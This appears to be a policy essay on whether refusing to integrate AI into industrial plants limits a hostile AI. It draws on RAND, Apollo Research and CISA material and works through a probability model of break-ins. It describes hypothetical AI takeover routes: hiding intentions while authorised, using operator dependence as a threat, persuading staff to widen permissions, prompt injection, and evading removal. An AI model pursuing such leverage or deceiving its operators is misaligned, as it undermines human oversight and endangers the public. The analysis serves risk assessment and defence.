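Under-reporting makes these accounts less certain. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies attackers had breached with these tools. The FBI named no victims in its December warning. In the Australian case, the government that ran the portal did not learn of the breach for three months.

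Investigators can also miss AI's role in an attack they know about. Dragos could describe what Claude did in Monterrey because Gambit had recovered the attacker's files. To the utility, the attempt on the gateway would have looked like any other automated password guessing. ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in the traffic it generates, but an attacker can easily change that. Some of the 57 attacks in Waterfall's count may therefore have involved AI that investigators did not detect.

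Reports can also overstate AI's role. Security companies attract attention when they find AI in an attack, and a victim may find it less embarrassing to blame AI than to admit that a default password let the attacker in. When an agency describes a script as AI-generated, a person may have planned the code and used AI only to write it out.

Under-reporting probably hides break-ins, such as an intruder quietly reading a controller as in the Siemens advisory, more than it hides physical effects such as blackouts. People notice when their city loses water, whoever caused it. Operators can still mistake sabotage for a fault, as Stuxnet seems to have been designed to make them do, and a small utility that keeps few records may never find out why a pump failed. But an attack large enough to give an AI power over a region would be very hard to keep out of the news.

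## What granted authority provides that intrusion does not

An AI able to break into a plant might still gain more from an operator's permission. With permission, it can spend years learning a plant that an intruder may have to leave within weeks, and the plant's operators may come to depend on it. Two premises of the irrelevance argument are that an intruder gains as much leverage as an authorised AI and that refusing permission does not hinder the AI. Both look weak wherever leverage takes time to build. Long access and operators' dependence matter much less to an AI that only wants to stop a pump for a few hours.

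### Physical control in RAND's scenarios

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND tried to work out how an AI could kill every human being. They considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and the mass production of powerful greenhouse gases. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the scientist, Michael Vermeer, reports the team's conclusion that an AI would fail unless it aimed at extinction, gained control of the key physical systems, persuaded people to help it and hide its actions, and could keep operating without human support.

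Both sides can accept RAND's requirement for physical control, because it doesn't settle whether refusing permission would keep the AI out. RAND's scenarios cover both approved and unapproved access. In the nuclear case, a government might deliberately bring AI into its decisions, or an AI might take unauthorised control through computer networks while safeguards were weak. Vermeer's article leaves open how an AI would gain control of launch systems or chemical plants. The requirement may still sound like a reason to withhold integration, especially as The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes it as the ability to "integrate with key cyber-physical systems".

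In the greenhouse gas scenario, Vermeer estimates that the AI would have to arrange the production of a few hundred megatons of these gases. An intruder might stop a chemical plant in minutes, but making many plants produce the wrong chemical for years would also require raw materials, maintenance and staff who didn't ask questions. Breaking into a controller wouldn't provide these. The AI would need a manager's authority, or would have to deceive a manager.

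The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that those who take power seldom kill everyone. It cites the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and led the country to surrender. An AI might likewise need only a show of strength, which greatly reduces the damage it would have to do. But a show of strength works only if people expect further attacks. An AI that lost its access after one blackout would struggle to convince anyone that resistance was pointless, unless it had access elsewhere that nobody had found.

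### Apollo Research's case for limiting permission

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a more direct case for restricting what operators grant. Researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI escape human control, or on how strong those abilities would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to work on three things outside the model:

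- The deployment context is what the AI is for and where it runs. Scanning a military archive and helping to aim weapons are different contexts, though both are military.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which the AI can affect the world, such as an internet connection.
- Permissions are what the AI may do with its affordances.

In the water plant, a link to the PLC would be an affordance, and the right to move the tank's level between three and five metres would be a permission. Stix and colleagues recommend granting only what the task requires. They class critical infrastructure as a high-stakes context because failures there can be severe and can spread before people can respond.

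Stix and colleagues assume that an AI can't use an ability without the matching affordance, as an AI with no access to email can't send any. That is true only if the AI can't get the affordance for itself, and believers in the intrusion route expect that it will. Stix and colleagues accept that this could happen, and warn of a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control or "could independently acquire" what it lacks. An AI could reach that state by exploiting weaknesses and gaining resources it was never meant to have. They recommend their framework for now and the near future, and concede that more advanced AIs may get around it.

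The framework's main attraction is that policymakers can apply it without first measuring what an AI can do. That advantage is shrinking for industrial plants. Restricting permissions protects a plant well against an AI that can't hack but less well against one that can, so an operator now needs some idea of the AI's hacking ability and the plant's defences to know how much refusing permission helps. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also treats access as partly a matter of skill. It lists gaining access to real-world systems, evading oversight and resisting shutdown among the things AI would have to do much better before people could lose control.

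Restrictions work much better against accidents. Stix and colleagues name two triggers for a loss of control: misalignment, in which an AI's goals differ from those people intended, and ordinary malfunction, which they think could happen even if researchers solved misalignment. A malfunctioning AI with authority over a pump can flood a street, but without that authority it would have little reason to break into the pump's controls. The Medicare breach shows that an agent may enter a system nobody sent it to attack, so withholding authority won't prevent every accident, but it should prevent most.

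Stix and colleagues also expect commercial and strategic pressure to weaken any restrictions as AIs become more useful and competitors adopt them. If so, withholding integration may fail because operators stop doing it, even if it would work when maintained. An AI might also persuade poorly informed staff to extend its permissions, and a policy of refusal helps only if staff stick to it.

The guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 mostly addresses the risk that an operator's own AI will make mistakes or that outsiders will exploit it. It predicts more AI-enabled attacks on existing systems but barely covers an AI that breaks in on its own initiative. The guidance is therefore good evidence about the risks of integration but little help in judging whether refusing integration would stop a hostile AI.

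### What an authorised AI can learn

Good data helps an AI control a plant, as Zhou and colleagues found when they gave their agents richer readings. An intruder can steal such readings and engineering drawings, but an authorised AI also has people who want to help it understand them. CISA and its partners note that good industrial data is hard to collect, particularly on rare events that affect safety, and that capturing it takes the operators' specialised knowledge. An authorised AI could ask an engineer why a certain pump trips every winter.

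The operator may even give the AI somewhere to practise, since the guidance recommends trying it out on test equipment, including hardware-in-the-loop systems, before using it in the working plant. This is sensible advice, but it would give a hostile AI something like the mock-up that Stuxnet's makers apparently had to build. The AI could make mistakes there without alarming anyone, as long as its behaviour didn't seem too strange to the engineers watching.

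Learning from the real plant takes time. An AI that monitors the plant with permission can wait years for a rare fault, whereas an intruder risks discovery for as long as it waits.

### Discovery and removal

Unlike an intruder, an authorised AI does not have to hide its presence on the network, only its intentions. Staff expect to see it there and have no reason to investigate its ordinary commands. If it slightly changes a setpoint to see how the plant responds, they may assume this is part of its job.

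On the other hand, the operator knows that the authorised AI is there. The guidance advises operators to log its decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, and to set bounds for detecting abnormal behaviour. An operator who followed this advice would quickly know which AI had tried to overfill the tank.

An intruder can stay anonymous, which could be a large advantage in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which 50 participants, about a third of them current or former US government officials, advised the president during a cyberattack. In the scenario, the attack struck vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants didn't know at first who was responsible. They wanted to prepare for conflict with China if it was the attacker, but wanted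 its help with containment if the attacker was a rogue AI, and they couldn't do both. They learned that AI agents had carried out the attack only in the second half, set a week later. The scenario's designers assumed that AI could do all this, so the exercises aren't evidence that it could, but they do suggest that an unauthorised AI could gain time by leaving officials unsure whom to blame.

Removing an authorised AI should be fairly simple, at least technically. CISA and its partners advise operators to negotiate contracts that let them switch AI features off, and to make sure the plant can fall back on conventional automation. An intruder is harder to remove because staff have to find every machine it has reached. Participants in the RAND exercises doubted that the government could shut down selected systems across the country, or even knew which to disconnect first. Smith and colleagues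 add that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information.

An intruder would probably be harder to remove than an authorised AI once people had decided to remove it. With an authorised AI, people are more likely to have trouble deciding to remove it than actually removing it.

### Dependence and the number of sites

People can come to depend on an AI they use, but not on an intruder. The guidance warns that manual skills can be lost and that systems whose decisions are hard to explain can take longer to repair. Dependence can be mild. In a fictional example in the guidance, an AI that predicts generator failures is supposed to reduce downtime by 25%. An operator who switched it off would lose that benefit, but the generator would still run. It would be much harder to give up an AI that had balanced a complicated grid for ten years if the people who used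 to do it had retired.

A threat may work better from an AI the operator depends on than from an intruder. The operator loses nothing by expelling an intruder that threatens to stop the water supply, but expelling an AI it depends on may itself interrupt the supply. The AI might not need to make a threat, since managers could overlook its odd behaviour to avoid having to replace it.

Integration can also spread across many sites without any hacking. A supplier might sell the same AI to hundreds of utilities and update all the copies at once, while each utility would see only its own decision to buy. RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving AI-enabled adversaries, though it thinks existing good practice, properly applied, could reduce the danger. An intruder seeking the same reach would usually have to find a weakness the sites shared or break into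 them one at a time.

### How integration can help an intruder

Even a trustworthy AI can make it easier for a hostile AI to enter a plant. CISA and its partners are especially concerned about AI that adds new paths into the plant from the internet. They advise operators to ask whether a supplier's product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud, because the product may make outside connections that the operator doesn't know about.

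The AI also needs credentials. If its account can change set values, anyone who takes over the account can change them too, and the changes will appear in the logs as the AI's. An attacker may also be able to change them without the account, by planting text that the AI treats as an instruction. The guidance lists this technique, called prompt injection, among the risks to AI in industrial systems. An AI that reads maintenance reports and also controls equipment would be an obvious target.

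Data feeds also help an intruder, because gathering readings from scattered sites in one place to train an AI makes them easier to steal. According to the guidance, attackers could use the collected readings to plan a more precisely targeted physical effect. A model trained on the readings may also retain traces of them long after the operator would have deleted the originals.

Operators can avoid some of these problems by sending data out through a one-way link, which the guidance prefers. But the collected data would still need protection, and a one-way link would not work for an operator who wants the AI to control anything.

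Integration can also make intruders easier to catch, because AI systems can look for unusual behaviour in both office and plant data. An operator who refuses all AI loses this way of detecting them.

### A hundred plants

An example shows which of these differences matter most. Suppose an AI tries to break into 100 plants, with a 5% chance of success at each. If the attempts are independent, it has a 99.4% chance of breaking into at least one plant, but only a 5% chance of breaking into any particular plant chosen in advance. Its chance of breaking into 20 or more is about one in ten million.

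Now suppose all 100 plants use the same equipment, and there is a 5% chance that a single flaw in it lets the AI take them all. The AI still takes five plants on average, but it gets either all 100 or none. Its chance of taking at least one falls to 5%, and its chance of taking 20 or more rises to 5%.

In the next case, the operators of 20 plants grant the AI authority, and it tries to break into the other 80 independently. The table compares the three cases.

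| Outcome | Independent break-ins | One shared flaw | Authority at 20 plants, independent break-ins at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one plant | 99.4% | 5% | 100% |
| One named plant | 5% | 5% | 100% if it is one of the 20, otherwise 5% |
| 20 or more plants | 1 in 10 million | 5% | 100% |
| 30 or more plants | Less than 1 in a quadrillion | 5% | About 1 in 150 |

If break-ins are independent, granting the AI authority over 20 plants hardly changes its chance of controlling at least one, because it would almost certainly have broken into one anyway. But the grant greatly raises its chance of controlling 20, and makes controlling 30 feasible because the AI then needs to break into only ten more. If the plants share a flaw, the chance of controlling 30 or more is 5% whether or not the 20 operators grant authority.

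How much permission matters for attacks on many plants therefore depends on how often the plants share weaknesses. Real plants fall somewhere between sharing every weakness and sharing none. Attackers got into the refrigeration systems of about 700 European victims through outdated remote-control modules, which looks more like a shared flaw. Large refineries and power stations differ more from one another, though some use the same controllers.

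The figures so far don't include how long an intruder can keep its access. If an intruder has a 5% chance of being evicted each day, it has about a 21% chance (0.95^30) of keeping its access for 30 days. The chance of breaking into a named plant and holding it for a month is then only about 1%. With independent break-ins at all 100 plants, the chance of holding at least one for a month is about 66%, well below the 99.4% chance of breaking into at least one.

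A shared flaw also helps defenders, because one operator who discovers it can warn the rest. If the AI holds all 100 plants and each operator has a 5% chance per day of noticing, the chance that none of them notices on a given day is 0.6%. If one warning were enough to get every operator to close the flaw, the AI would probably lose access to all the plants within a day or two. In practice some operators would react slowly, as the second wave of refrigeration attacks showed.

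A 5% daily chance of eviction is high for a plant that isn't looking for intruders. Sandworm spent months inside Ukrainian power companies before the 2015 blackout, but at 5% a day an intruder would have about a 1% chance of lasting three months. If the daily chance were 0.1%, an intruder would have a 97% chance of lasting a month and a 69% chance of lasting a year. The 5% figure is more realistic where staff are watching closely, as they presumably would be after an AI had made a threat.

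Authority at the 20 plants doesn't carry the same daily risk, because the operators invited the AI in. The risk appears if the AI openly misbehaves, because the operators would then know what to switch off. If one supplier had sold them all the same AI, they might all drop it on the same day. Whether they could run the plants without it would depend on how much they relied on it.

The 100% figures also hold only if the operators granted enough authority to be useful. If the AI may only move a tank's level between three and five metres, and the PLC enforces those limits, authority at 20 plants gives it very little leverage. It would still have to break through the limits, though it would start from a better position than an outsider.

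The same arithmetic applies to an AI that only watches for intruders. Suppose its connection raises the chance of a break-in at one plant from 5% to 10%, but its monitoring also raises the daily chance of eviction from 5% to 10%. The chance that an intruder gets in and stays for a month falls from about 1.1% to 0.4%. If the monitoring raises the daily chance of eviction only to 6%, the chance of a month-long intrusion rises to about 1.6%. The AI makes such an intrusion less likely only if it raises the daily chance of eviction above roughly 7%. An intruder that needs just an hour benefits from the extra connection either way, so an operator who mainly fears a quick shutdown has less reason to connect the AI.

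### The leverage that depends on deployment choices

An attacker trying only to disrupt some plant briefly depends very little on the authority operators grant, because it can choose among many weak sites and doesn't have to maintain its access. Controls on the AI itself probably do more to prevent such attacks than any one utility's refusal to grant it authority. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend that governments strengthen the protection of model weights, the parameters someone would need to run a stolen copy.

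Lasting damage depends partly on deployment choices. Permission gives an AI data and time, which it would need to damage unusual machinery except by luck. It would need them much less to wreck standard equipment, as the attackers at the Israeli food producer did without permission. A relief valve or a separate safety system stops an authorised AI as well as an intruder, so an operator who grants authority can still limit the damage.

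Deployment choices matter much more for attacks that need particular plants, or many plants at once. Each operator may reasonably conclude that its own decision makes little difference, even as the same AI spreads through a whole region's utilities. A regulator could see this pattern when a single utility could not, and might sensibly limit how many critical plants rely on one supplier's AI.

Granted authority matters most for sustained control that an AI can use as a threat. An intruder can keep secret access for a long time, but once it reveals itself, its only leverage over the operator is the damage it can do before staff remove it. An AI that people can't do without keeps its leverage after they discover what it is doing. Operators who can run a plant by hand and restore it quickly limit what an AI can gain through either intrusion or granted authority.

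The strong reading, that withholding integration changes nothing, is wrong because dependence gives an AI lasting power that break-ins can't. The weak reading remains plausible for brief disruption at poorly defended sites, but it is much less convincing for control of a region's power or water, unless shared flaws turn out to be common and defenders are slow to fix them.

The degree of integration also matters. An operator gives up far more control by letting an AI run the plant until nobody else can than by letting it read data or adjust a set value within enforced limits. The plant may come to depend on the AI gradually, without anyone deciding that it should.
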